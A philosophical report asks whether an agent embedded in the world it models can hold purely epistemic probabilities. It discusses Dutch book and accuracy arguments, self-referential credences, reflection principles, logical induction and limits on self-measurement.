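# Whether subjective probability can be purely epistemic for an agent that is part of the world it models

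## What is an embedded agent, and what would make its probabilities purely epistemic?

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly an agent believes something. Philosophers and decision theorists usually treat it as a record of the agent's evidence, separate from what the agent wants and goes on to do. That separation is harder to accept when the belief is about the believer than when it is about tomorrow's weather. Suppose a walker, Ruth, comes to a ditch that she can either jump or avoid by walking ten minutes to a bridge. She does not yet know whether she will jump, or whether she would clear the ditch if she did, and her own estimate of her chances affects both. If she thinks she will probably fall in, she will take the bridge, and if she does jump, a confident run-up will carry her further than a hesitant one.

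William James described an early version of this case in a passage that *Self-Verifying Beliefs* reprints. He imagines himself in the Alps, where the only way out is a terrible leap. Hope steadies his feet and he gets across. But if he is afraid, or thinks it wrong to act on an assumption that past experience has not verified, he hesitates until he is exhausted, then jumps badly and fails.

### Credence, coherence and expected utility

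"Credence" is another word for subjective probability. Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability: truths that are certain get 1, contradictions get 0, and the credence that one of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Suppose Ruth has credence 0.4 that she will jump and land on the far bank, and 0.1 that she will jump and fall in. Coherence then requires credence 0.5 that she will jump and 0.5 that she won't.

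A conditional probability is the credence in one thing on the supposition of another. It is a ratio: the credence in both together, divided by the credence in the thing supposed. Ruth's credence that she will land, given that she jumps, is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. (The ratio has no value if her credence that she will jump is 0.)

Bayes' rule covers learning. On learning some evidence for certain, the agent moves to the credence she previously had conditional on that evidence. Say Ruth starts with credence 0.5 that the ditch is narrow. Then a dog clears it. She thinks a dog would manage that with probability 0.9 if the ditch is narrow and 0.3 if it is wide, so her earlier credence that the dog would clear it was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Her new credence that the ditch is narrow is

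P(narrow | dog clears it) = P(dog clears it | narrow) × P(narrow) / P(dog clears it) = 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.75.

Utility measures how much an agent values an outcome, and an option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose landing dry is worth 10 to Ruth, falling in −20, and walking to the bridge 2. If her credence that she would clear the ditch is 0.8, jumping has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, so she should jump. If her credence is 0.7, the expected utility of jumping is only 1, so she should walk. The break-even credence is about 0.73. A small loss of confidence can therefore send her to the bridge, where she won't learn whether she would have cleared the ditch.

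### Why credences should be coherent

*Should we agree?* (2022), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, sorts the arguments for rules like coherence into two kinds. Pragmatic arguments, the most famous being the betting arguments, are based on the harmful practical consequences of bad credences. Epistemic arguments are based on what makes credences good or bad purely as representations of the world.

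The betting argument starts by linking credence to price. For the philosopher Alan Hájek, a credence of one half in heads corresponds to valuing a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes an agent who has credence 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. She will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. A bookmaker who sells her both bets collects $1.02 and pays back $1, so she loses two cents whether or not the statement is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the subjective theory of probability, used "coherent" for degrees of belief that do not allow a Dutch book, according to the encyclopedia's separate entry, also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*.

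The accuracy argument uses a scoring rule instead of a bookmaker. A scoring rule is a formula that penalises a credence by its distance from the truth, where 1 is the ideal credence in a truth and 0 the ideal credence in a falsehood. The Brier score is the sum of the squared distances, so lower is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the simple example of an agent with credence 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation. Whichever is true, her penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, again whichever is true. The incoherent agent could therefore have known, without evidence about the world, that she was further from the truth than she needed to be. More generally, under the Brier score and a wide family of similar rules, every incoherent set of credences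 has a coherent alternative that scores better in every possible world, and no coherent set has such an alternative.

Both arguments assume that the facts stay the same while the credences vary. The accuracy argument makes this assumption when it compares credences "in every possible world". Suppose Ruth, already committed to the jump, has credence 0.9 that she will land and 0.2 that she will fall in. These add up to 1.1, so she is incoherent, and the pair 0.85 and 0.15 would get a lower penalty in both worlds, 0.045 rather than 0.05 if she lands and 1.445 rather than 1.45 if she falls. But suppose also that she will land if her credence in landing stays at 0.9, and will lose her nerve and fall if it is any lower. If she switches to the coherent pair, she will fall, and her penalty will be 1.445 instead of 0.05. The world-by-world comparison is correct but a bad guide to which credences she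 should adopt, because it holds fixed which world she will be in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is plausible to reject a dominated option (one that some rival beats in every world) only where the choice between the options does not influence how the world is.

The Dutch book argument depends on the assumption at a different step, the one from credence to price. The sure loss survives without the assumption, since two bets that together guarantee a dollar will pay it even if the bettor's confidence decides which of them wins. But if someone sells Ruth a bet that pays when she lands on the far bank, she has a new reason to jump and may also become more nervous. The price she would pay for that bet is then a poor guide to the credence she had before anyone offered it.

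### Agents outside and inside their world

The assumption seems harmless if we picture the agent as separate from its environment, as decision theory often does. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy, to make this picture explicit. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him it is a function from button presses to images. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to affect, so her choice of action is itself a fact about that environment. She is smaller than the environment, so she cannot hold a complete model of it, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything else in it.

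AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, is a precise counterpart to Alexei. It spreads its probability over all computable environments, giving more weight to those that shorter programs can generate, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it is a different and more powerful kind of thing than anything it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". They use "embedded" for agents that have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of parts similar to the environment's own.

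Ruth, like every human being, is an embedded agent. This makes little practical difference to most of her beliefs. The width of the ditch, for example, doesn't depend on what she thinks. But being embedded matters for propositions that involve her, such as that she will jump or that she will land.

Such dependence still leaves Ruth something sensible to believe. *Confidence-Enhanced Performance* (Compte and Postlewaite, 2004) studies a lawyer who wins more cases when he feels sure of himself. Its model differs from standard decision theory, which takes the probabilities of outcomes as given from outside. In the model, the chance of success is the chance a fully confident agent would have, multiplied by a factor that rises with the success rate the agent perceives in his own past. Ruth's case has the same structure if her credence matches the success rate she perceives. Let *c* be her credence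 that she would clear the ditch if she jumped, and let her actual chance of clearing it be 0.3 + 0.6*c*. If *c* is 0.5, her chance is 0.6 and she has underrated herself, while if *c* is 0.9, her chance is 0.84 and she has overrated herself. Her credence equals her chance only at 0.75, since 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75.

A credence of this kind is a fixed point, meaning that the agent still judges it correct after she counts the effects of holding it. Ruth has exactly one because any increase in her confidence raises her chance of success by a smaller amount, a condition that Compte and Postlewaite impose mostly for technical convenience. If her chance had simply equalled her confidence, every credence from 0 to 1 would have been a fixed point. Compte and Postlewaite survey experiments on anxiety, mood and performance, and grant that only about half of that work supports their specific assumption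 that confidence depends on an agent's record at related tasks. The logical difficulty arises if confidence has any effect on success, whatever the size of that effect in real people.

### What "purely epistemic" claims

Embedded agents make it harder to hold that probability depends only on information. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that probabilities express ignorance, and that ignorance is a fact about someone's state of mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Probability is in the Mind* (2008) defends this view with the example of someone who knows that a coin is biased, but not which way. A frequentist, who takes the probability of heads to be the rate at which heads would come up in the long run, would say it could be anything except 0.5. Yudkowsky says it is 0.5, because the number describes what the person knows. He adds that a robot that could observe the toss closely and knew enough physics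 might predict it with 90 per cent accuracy, but that neither the robot's probability nor the person's would be the "real" one.

He makes the same point with four cards, two aces and two twos, of which a player draws two. If the player truthfully answers yes to "Are you holding at least one ace?", the probability that he has both aces is 1/5. If the player truthfully answers yes to "Are you holding the ace of spades?", the probability is 1/3. The questioner has learned different things in the two cases, and the results are paradoxical only if one thinks of the probability as a property of the cards.

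All this is persuasive about coins and cards, which aren't affected by anyone's opinion of them. Yudkowsky's Bayesian locates uncertainty in an agent's beliefs (the map), not in the world they describe (the territory). But Ruth's beliefs are part of the world, and they affect what her legs do.

Calling a probability "subjective" does not settle whether it is epistemic. Bacciagaluppi (2019), in *Unscrambling Subjective and Epistemic Probabilities*, argues that philosophers often confuse the distinction between subjective and objective, which concerns what a probability is, with the distinction between epistemic and ontic, which concerns what it is about. The notes to the published chapter give examples. Beethoven was probably born on 16 December 1770, but the documents establish only his baptism on the 17th, so a credence about his birthday concerns a settled fact that we do not know. A credence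 about whether an atom will decay in the next hour is also subjective, but it may concern something that the present state of the world does not determine.

*My Struggles with the Block Universe* (2014), the collected correspondence of the physicist Christopher Fuchs, contains a similar point. One correspondent, Wayne, complains that de Finetti wrongly infers, from the fact that every judgment belongs to a subject, that a judgment can only be about something subjective. By that reasoning, everything would be subjective, including tables. So Ruth's credences can be entirely hers and still be about the ditch. Climenhaga goes further and denies that probability talk in epistemology is primarily about psychological states. But agents do have degrees of confidence, whatever one calls them, and one can still ask what those degrees are responsive to. In what follows, "epistemic" covers this too: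 a credence is epistemic to the extent that it is responsive to evidence and truth rather than to what the agent would like.

Calling an agent's probabilities *purely* epistemic therefore means making three claims, about coverage, settlement and identification. This division is the report's own, and none of the authors above uses it. It is useful because the claims can fail separately, and an argument against one is often mistaken for an argument against all three.

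Coverage is the claim that a single coherent distribution can extend to everything the agent can consider, including its own credences and choices. Ruth would need credences about the width of the ditch, whether she will jump, and how confident she will be when she reaches the edge. Alexei doesn't need credences about himself, since nothing in his game is about him.

The settlement claim is that evidence and accuracy alone determine which distribution the agent should have. But evidence and accuracy can seem to conflict even for an agent outside its world. In an example from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, and has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every pair of credences with a better Brier score than hers however the coin lands has a credence in heads other than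 0.7, which goes against her evidence. The natural reply is that a 0.7 chance of heads is also evidence of a 0.3 chance of tails, so she was ignoring evidence from the start.

Ruth's case is harder to answer, because confidence improves her performance. Suppose she jumps ditches regularly, dismisses half her failures as flukes, and then forgets them. In the model of Compte and Postlewaite, with the numbers above, her perceived success rate settles at about 0.92 and her true rate at about 0.85. If she remembered every failure, both would be 0.75. Her overestimate therefore helps her clear more ditches, but if settlement holds, that benefit gives her no reason to believe the 0.92 figure, though James would have disagreed.

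Finally, identification is the claim that one can tell what an agent's credences are without first fixing what it wants. In everyday talk, people take this for granted. Ruth may walk to the bridge because she doubts she can jump the ditch or because she hates cold water, and these seem to be different facts about her. Wayne relies on the same distinction in *My Struggles with the Block Universe* when he writes that matters of taste enter decisions through utilities. But Ruth's behaviour alone is not enough to tell her credences from her utilities. She will take the bridge if her credence in clearing the ditch is 0.7 and falling in has a utility of −20, and also if her credence is 0.8 and falling in has a utility of −40.

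Leonard Savage's theory tries to recover the credences from a much larger pattern of choices, and in Richard Jeffrey's theory some of the ambiguity remains even when every preference is known. The epistemic view, as stated, has some of the same problem. Yudkowsky's Bayesian justifies the figure 0.5 by appealing to the bets he would otherwise lose and to how heavily he weighs each outcome when he plans, and he is happy with "calling my outcome-weighting a probability". But an agent can weigh an outcome heavily because it thinks the outcome is likely or because it cares a lot about what happens there. The identification claim requires a way to tell these two reasons apart without assuming that the agent's utilities are already known.

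## Can an agent hold coherent probabilities about its own probabilities?

Ruth's confidence affected her chance of clearing the ditch, but one credence, 0.75, still matched the chance it produced. For some propositions about an agent's own credences, no such value exists. Let C be a proposition that is true exactly when the agent's credence in C is below 1/2. If Ruth has credence 0.3 in C, then C is true and she should have been more confident. If she has credence 0.8, then C is false and she should have been less confident. Her chance at the ditch rose smoothly with her confidence, but the truth value of C drops from 1 to 0 when her credence reaches 1/2, and it never equals her credence.

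Mahtani, in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, notes that a sentence like C differs from the liar sentence ("this sentence is not true"), which leads to contradiction whether we call it true or false. Once Ruth has a credence in C, C is either true or false, and a friend who knows her credence can be certain which. Mahtani compares such cases to what Roy Sorensen calls epistemic blindspots, which are consistent claims that a particular person cannot have a true belief in. For example, anyone except Ruth could have a true belief that Ruth has no beliefs.

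Propositions like C can also come up in ordinary life. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) adapts a case from Hilary Greaves in which Alice is up for promotion. Her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she is very bad at pretending. So she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2. Logicians can also construct C without a story, using the method Gödel used for his incompleteness theorem, in a language that includes arithmetic and a predicate for the agent's credences.

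One could keep C out by arranging credences in a hierarchy, so that each level applies only to sentences about lower levels. Campbell-Moore objects that such a language cannot easily express ordinary generalisations, such as the claim that Artemisa is certain that Chris has some non-extremal degrees of belief. A hierarchy would also do little to support the coverage claim, since Alice can consider whether she will be promoted.

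### Why coherence conflicts with certainty about one's own credences

Write P for the agent's credences, and let B be the proposition that her credence in C is below 1/2. Suppose that:

1. her credences are coherent;
2. she is certain that C is true exactly when B is;
3. she is certain of her own credences, so that if P(C) is below 1/2 she is certain of B, and if P(C) is 1/2 or more she is certain of not-B.

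An agent with coherent credences assigns the same probability to two propositions if she is certain that they have the same truth value, so P(C) = P(B). If P(C) is below 1/2, then P(B) = 1 by assumption 3, so P(C) = 1, which is a contradiction. If P(C) is at least 1/2, then she is certain of not-B, and coherence requires P(B) = 0. P(C) is then also 0, which again is a contradiction. Since P(C) is a single number, one of these two cases must hold, so the three assumptions cannot all be true.

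Assumption 3 is an introspection principle, which requires an agent's credences about her own credences to be right. Schechter points out in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* that the proof needs much less than certainty. Suppose the agent thinks it more likely than not that her credence in C is on the side of 1/2 where it is. If P(C) is below 1/2, then P(B) is above 1/2, and so is P(C). If P(C) is at least 1/2, then P(B) is below 1/2, and so is P(C). Both cases are contradictory, so a coherent agent who accepts assumption 2 never has credence above 1/2 in the truth about which side of 1/2 her credence in C is on.

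Andy Egan and Adam Elga would reject assumption 2 in Alice's case. They argue that a rational agent never learns that she is an anti-expert, someone whose opinions on a question are wrong, so Alice should not believe what she hears about her boss. This seems hard to accept if her evidence about the boss is good. Campbell-Moore adds that the same reply does not work for the C that logicians construct, because there the equivalence of B and C is a theorem of arithmetic. In that case, the agent must give up either coherence or certainty about her own credences.

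### Caie's case for incoherent credences

In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie rejected coherence as a requirement of rationality. He argued partly from the conflict with introspection and partly from accuracy. For the accuracy argument, suppose Ruth has credence *x* in C and credence *y* in not-C, and her penalty is the sum of the squared errors, as in the Brier score. If *x* is below 1/2, C is true and her penalty is (1 − *x*)² + *y*². If *x* is 1/2 or more, C is false and her penalty is *x*² + (1 − *y*)².

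If she is coherent, *y* = 1 − *x*. Her penalty is then 2(1 − *x*)² when *x* is below 1/2, which is always more than 1/2, and 2*x*² otherwise, which is at least 1/2. Her lowest possible penalty is therefore 1/2, when she has credence 1/2 in each. But if she has credence 1/2 in C and 1 in not-C, then C is false, her certainty of not-C adds nothing to her penalty, and the total is 1/4. No pair of credences gives a lower total, because the penalty from C alone is always at least 1/4.

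| Credence in C | Credence in not-C | C is | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | true | 0.98 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | true | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | false | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 |

The usual accuracy argument for coherence still applies to Caie's pair, (0.5, 1), on its own terms. If C is true, that pair's penalty is 1.25 and the coherent pair (0.25, 0.75) has a penalty of 1.125. If C is false, the penalties are 0.25 and 0.125, so the coherent pair has the lower penalty either way. But if Ruth adopted the coherent pair, her credence in C would fall below 1/2, which would make C true, so her penalty would be 1.125 and never 0.125. The same problem appeared when Ruth's nerve depended on her confidence, but here the dependence is logical. Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* describes a causal version in which a yoga student will manage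 a handstand if and only if her credence that she will is at most 0.5.

Caie later raised the same difficulty for Bas van Fraassen's argument from calibration. Someone's credences are calibrated if they match the frequency of truths among similar claims. For example, a credence of 1/4 that each card in a 52-card deck is a diamond is calibrated, because a quarter of the cards are diamonds. Mahtani explains why nobody can be calibrated about her own C. If Annie's credence in such a sentence is below 1/2, then every similar sentence in which she has that credence is true, so the frequency of truths is 1. If her credence is 1/2 or more, the frequency is 0. Van Fraassen held that an agent is irrational if her having certain credences implies a priori that no extension of them to similar claims could be calibrated. On that view Annie is irrational if she has any opinion about C, and Caie objects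 that this conflicts with the principle that ought implies can. He thinks a defender of calibration can say at most that she should come as close to it as possible, and in some cases the closest credences are incoherent.

### Campbell-Moore's reply

Campbell-Moore replied to Caie in 2015 and extended the reply in her thesis. She accepts the arithmetic but rejects the rule behind it, that an agent should adopt whichever credences would be most accurate once adopted. Her main objection is that a rule strong enough to overturn coherence also overturns other things Caie would presumably want to keep.

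For example, take C and a second sentence that is obviously equivalent to it. The most accurate credences are 1/2 in C and 0 in the second sentence, so the agent should give different credences to the same claim. Or take a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is above −1/4 and below 1/2. Unless we assume from the start that credences lie between 0 and 1, the most accurate credence is −1/4, which makes the sentence false and incurs a penalty of only 1/16. We can forbid negative credences, but accuracy no longer explains why they are forbidden.

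The results of Caie's rule also depend on the choice of scoring rule. The standard argument for coherence is much less sensitive to that choice. Campbell-Moore constructs a sentence that is true if either the agent's credence in it is at most 0.5, or both that credence is at most 0.6 and the agent's credence in its negation is at least 0.2. Under the Brier score, the best credences are 0.6 in the sentence and 0.2 in its negation, with a penalty of 0.20. If the penalty is the absolute distance from the truth, the best credences are 0.5 and 0. Campbell-Moore shows that absolute distance corresponds to a version of the Dutch book test in which the agent must minimize her guaranteed loss, so an agent who follows Caie's rule with the Brier score will sometimes fail that test.

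The most damaging example for Caie's rule concerns introspection. Let D be true exactly when the agent's credence in D is at most 1/2. The most accurate credence she can have in D is 1/2, which makes D true. But D is equivalent to a claim about her own credence, so she has credence 1/2 in a fact about herself. Caie gave up coherence partly because it conflicts with introspection, yet an agent who follows his rule gives up coherence and is still uncertain about her own credence.

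None of this proves the rule wrong. Caie could accept every example, on the ground that a sentence with arbitrary truth conditions will naturally favour arbitrary credences. Campbell-Moore says only that the usual accuracy criterion now looks more tenable than it did. To defend it, she follows Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein, who distinguish how accurate credences would be if the agent adopted them from how accurate they look from the agent's present point of view. They hold that credences are good when they fit the world, and that making the world fit them does not count.

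This is plausible for belief, but in the case of C it leaves an introspective agent with no stable credences. Suppose her credences in C and not-C are 1/3 and 2/3. She knows this, so she knows that C is true, and from her point of view the best credences are 1 and 0. Once she adopts them, C is false, and the best credences are 0 and 1, then 1 and 0 again, without end. Campbell-Moore finds stable states only by giving up the assumption that a credence is a single number. For instance, if the agent's state is represented by the set containing 0 and 1, each member is the best credence given the other, so the set as a whole does not change.

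Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues for a related answer, that the agent should suspend judgment about C and that an imprecise credence represents this suspended judgment. But a new paradoxical sentence about suspended judgment itself raises the same problem, and Bowen responds by allowing indeterminate attitudes.

Mahtani suggests a similar change to the calibration argument, which is to ask whether Annie's credences could be calibrated if they belonged to someone else. Caie replies that he finds it hard to see why we should care about this unless calibration is a goal that an agent ought to strive for. The dispute about accuracy also depends on whether accuracy is a goal. If it is, it is odd to ignore what happens when the agent adopts the credences. If accuracy is only a standard for judging credences, then Caie's pair is a clever way to get a good score,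 but that doesn't make it more rational.

### Does C refute coherence or only perfect self-knowledge?

C violates no axiom of probability. An agent can have credence 1/2 in each of C, not-C and B, and be certain that B and C are equivalent. Her credences are coherent. She is not accurate about them, since her credence in C is not below 1/2 and she gives that fact only credence 1/2, but the axioms do not require accuracy. So C rules out coherence only if rationality requires her to be certain of her own credences.

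Many philosophers have thought that coherence requires an agent to know its own degrees of belief. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, argues against them. She follows Frank Ramsey in treating a degree of belief as a disposition to act, and people are often wrong about their dispositions. Someone may sincerely deny holding racist beliefs and still, in an experiment, choose between otherwise identical job applications based on the racial associations of the names. Roush regards the denial as a mistake about what the person believes. Whether someone has a certain degree of belief is a contingent fact, and having the belief does not automatically give her knowledge of it.

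Defenders of the requirement argue that an agent who is wrong or unsure about her own credences will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Roush replies that the loss does not follow, and that the argument is appealing partly because we picture a bettor announcing her odds. In announcing them, she can be reporting how she thinks she would bet or committing herself to taking the bets, and it is careless to assume that such a report must be true.

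Self-Respect is the principle usually used to connect credences with beliefs about credences. It requires an agent's credence in A to be *r* on the supposition that her credence in A is *r*. The principle fails badly for C. If the agent supposes that her credence in C is 0.3, her conditional credence in C is 1, and if she supposes that it is 0.8, her conditional credence is 0. She can avoid violating the principle only by giving zero credence to every exact value her credence in C could have, including the true one. Roush proposes a generalisation, No Gratuitous Interference, and argues that it protects an agent from sure loss even when her beliefs about her beliefs are wrong.

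Roush's examples are of people whose minds are partly hidden from them, but even an agent that sees its own state perfectly cannot use what it sees without changing that state. Suppose a computer program prints the credence it has stored for C, and the number is 0.5. If C is about the credence the program had a moment ago, it can now conclude without difficulty that C is false. If C is about the credence it has now, drawing that conclusion lowers its credence to 0, which makes C true and the printout out of date. Schechter takes a similar distinction from Elga, between learning what one's credence should have been before learning that very fact and learning what it should be afterwards.

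Dropping the assumption of perfect self-knowledge does not remove every paradox. Schechter derives one from a far weaker principle, that nobody should give positive credence to the conjunction "A, and the rational credence in A is 0". Let L be true exactly when the rational credence in L is 0. By the principle, the rational credence in "L, and the rational credence in L is 0" is 0. Both halves of that conjunction are equivalent to L, so the rational credence in L is also 0, which proves L. If whatever we can prove deserves some credence, the rational credence in L must be more than 0, which is a contradiction. The argument does not use the principles of logic that people usually blame for the liar paradox, such as excluded middle or proof by contradiction. Anyone who wants credences about credences therefore has to show that the principles they keep are consistent.

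### Knowing one's credences to any finite precision

*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz, 2013) proves that a coherent distribution over a language with a symbol for that same distribution can satisfy a reflection principle for every sentence. This is an introspection principle with a margin. If the agent's credence in a sentence lies strictly between two rational numbers *a* and *b*, then the agent is certain that it does.

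The proof starts with all the coherent distributions that are certain of the axioms of arithmetic. It assigns to each such distribution P the set of distributions that are right about P to any finite precision. The goal is to find a P that belongs to its own set. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a form that covers infinitely many dimensions, guarantees one if the sets meet three conditions. First, each set must have at least one member, and it does because a distribution can treat the probability symbol as a name for P and be right about it. Second, each set must contain every mixture of its members, and it does because if two distributions are both certain of something, so is any average of them. Third, if a sequence of distributions converges, and a sequence of members drawn from their respective sets also converges, the limit of the members must belong to the set assigned to the limit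 of the distributions. The strict inequalities ensure this, because if P gives a sentence a value strictly between *a* and *b*, so does every distribution close enough to P.

Exact introspection fails the last condition. Consider a sequence of distributions that give C the probabilities 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. Someone with exact knowledge of any of these distributions would be certain that the probability of C is below 1/2. The limiting distribution gives C a probability of exactly 1/2, and someone with exact knowledge of it would be certain that the probability is not below 1/2.

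The reflection principle implies that P(C) = 1/2. If P(C) were below 1/2, the agent would be certain that it was, and so certain of C, making P(C) = 1. If P(C) were above 1/2, she would be certain that it was, and so certain of not-C, making P(C) = 0. Both cases are contradictory. For any two rational numbers on either side of 1/2, such as 0.499 and 0.501, she is certain that her credence in C lies between them, but she has credence 1/2 that it is below 1/2.

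If the agent's credence is below 1/2, it is at least 1/*n* below for some whole number *n*. She gives credence 0 to each of these possibilities separately but credence 1/2 to the claim that one of them holds. Her credences therefore violate countable additivity, the rule that extends the addition of probabilities to infinite lists of incompatible possibilities. (Coherence requires only the finite version.) For Schechter's sentence L, the principle yields credence 0, with certainty that this credence is smaller than any positive fraction. L is then true, so the distribution avoids the paradox by giving credence 0 to a truth about itself that others can prove.

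A more practical problem is that no computer program can calculate coherent credences that give the axioms of arithmetic probability 1. If one could, we could use it to build a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic whose axioms a program could list, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Campbell-Moore calls the result interesting but prefers to reformulate introspection with a truth predicate, so that a consistent theory of truth blocks the contradiction. Later work uses reflective oracles to let agents reason about worlds containing agents like themselves. These oracles also rely on a fixed-point theorem, and they answer at random when the probability they are asked about equals the threshold.

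### Logical induction

Embedded agents have to compute their credences, which raises a problem even when they aren't reasoning about themselves. Coherence requires credence 1 in every logical truth. But Ruth may know the definition of π and have no idea whether its trillionth decimal digit is a 7. Her uncertainty is logical, since the answer follows from what she knows, and a credence of 1/10 seems sensible. A computer program can be uncertain about a proposition like B in the same way, because whether its credence in C is below 1/2 is a fact about the output of a calculation it may not have finished.

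*Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, 2016) gives a theory of such credences. It describes a market where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day an algorithm sets prices from 0 to 1, which serve as its credences, and a theorem prover gradually proves more sentences. The traders are computer programs that run reasonably fast (in polynomial time) and place orders based on the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, counting every outcome that the theorem prover has not yet excluded. The algorithm is a logical inductor if none of these traders exploits it.

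This requirement is weaker than the one in the Dutch book argument, because a logical inductor may lose some money to a clever trader, but not an unlimited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such an algorithm exists by describing one. Each day it simulates more of the possible traders, limits their budgets, and searches for prices at which their combined orders would gain almost nothing. The orders must vary continuously with the prices, because otherwise such prices might not exist.

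Suppose each sentence in a series states that a more distant digit of π is a 7. If one in ten of these sentences is true and no fast trader can find a pattern in them, the market's prices for successive sentences approach 1/10, long before anyone has calculated the digits. If the series instead consists of theorems that a fast program can list, the prices approach 1, even when the proofs take far longer to find.

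A market version of C needs a new sentence for each day. Let the sentence for day *n* be true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 1/2. If the price is 0.45, the sentence is true, and a trader who buys a share gains 55 cents. If the price is 0.55, the sentence is false, and a trader who sells a share keeps 55 cents. Consider a trader that buys whenever the price is below 1/2 by more than some fixed margin and sells whenever it is above 1/2 by more than that margin. Its profits would grow without limit if the price were outside the margin infinitely often, so this can happen only finitely often. The same is true for any margin, however small, so the price of the day's sentence converges to 1/2. A trader that switched from buying to selling exactly at 1/2 might do better, but the rules exclude it because its orders would change discontinuously with the price.

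Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to a person whose friend has a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how confident she is that her confidence in this very claim will be below 80 per cent at ten o'clock tomorrow. If she is sure at that time that the claim is true, her confidence is above 80 per cent and the claim is false, and if she is sure that it is false, her confidence is below 80 per cent and the claim is true. She ends up so close to 80 per cent that she cannot tell whether the scanner will show a value above or below it.

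The market also satisfies an approximate introspection principle. If a price is inside a given interval by at least a small margin, the market assigns a price close to 1 to the statement that the first price is in that interval. Both the margin and the error shrink to zero over time. This resembles the reflection principle that Christiano and his coauthors proved consistent, except that a program can compute these prices.

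A logical inductor's prices converge to coherent probabilities, but the prices on a given day may be incoherent. For example, the market may price two contradictory sentences at 0.7 and 0.6 because neither the theorem prover nor any trader has yet detected the contradiction. The theorems give no useful bound on how long such mistakes last, and the algorithm used to prove that logical inductors exist is far too slow to run in practice.

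## Can an agent learn by Bayes' rule about a world that contains it?

An agent can have coherent credences about itself and still be unable to learn. When Ruth watched the dog clear the ditch and updated by Bayes' rule, her list of hypotheses covered only the ditch. Hypotheses about the whole world would also have to describe Ruth, which could cause three problems. Each hypothesis might be too big for her to hold. Her predictions might change what happens. The true hypothesis might also be missing from her list, and then the theorems showing that a Bayesian will learn the truth would not apply to her.

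### A self-model has to leave something out

To model the world in every detail, Emmy would have to model herself in every detail. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this self-model would be as big as she is. Suppose Emmy has a thousand bits of memory. Unless their contents follow some pattern, recording their exact state takes all thousand bits and leaves no room for the ditch. Her memory is already a perfect record of itself, but she learns nothing about the rest of the world from that.

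This rules out complete detail, but Emmy can use a coarse model, as people do when they think about tables and chairs instead of atoms. Ruth's model of herself may contain little more than the strength of her legs and the state of her nerves. Emmy can also use a compressed model, since something large can have a short description. A program can even contain its own complete source code. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the exact initial conditions, yet be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. So the size argument does not by itself exclude the true hypothesis from Emmy's list, but it does mean that she will often be unable to tell what that hypothesis predicts.

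Breuer (1995) proves in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds whether the system is classical or quantum, and whether it evolves deterministically or by chance. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) attributes the classical result to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system.

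An observer whose memory is part of the world can't tell all the world's states apart by consulting that memory. For example, a world consisting of a coin and a one-bit memory that reads "heads" or "tails" has four possible states, but the memory has only two. If the memory reads "heads", the coin may show heads, or it may show tails and the memory may be wrong. Nothing in the memory distinguishes these cases. Adding a second bit of memory to check the first gives the world eight states, but the memory only four. The observer may have good reason to think her memory is reliable, but she can't establish this by consulting it.

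Breuer's theorem limits what an observer can know about the present state of the whole system that contains her, but she can still have credences about it. She can give 0.99 to the states in which her memory is right and 0.01 to the rest, which is all the coverage claim requires.

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) derives a limit on inference that no amount of memory would remove. He defines an inference device as anything that can be set up in different ways and gives a yes-or-no answer, which includes instruments, computers that make predictions, and memories. A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. Wolpert proves that for every device there is a quantity it cannot infer. One such quantity is the device's own answer, since neither "yes" nor "no" is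 a correct answer to "Is your answer to this question no?"

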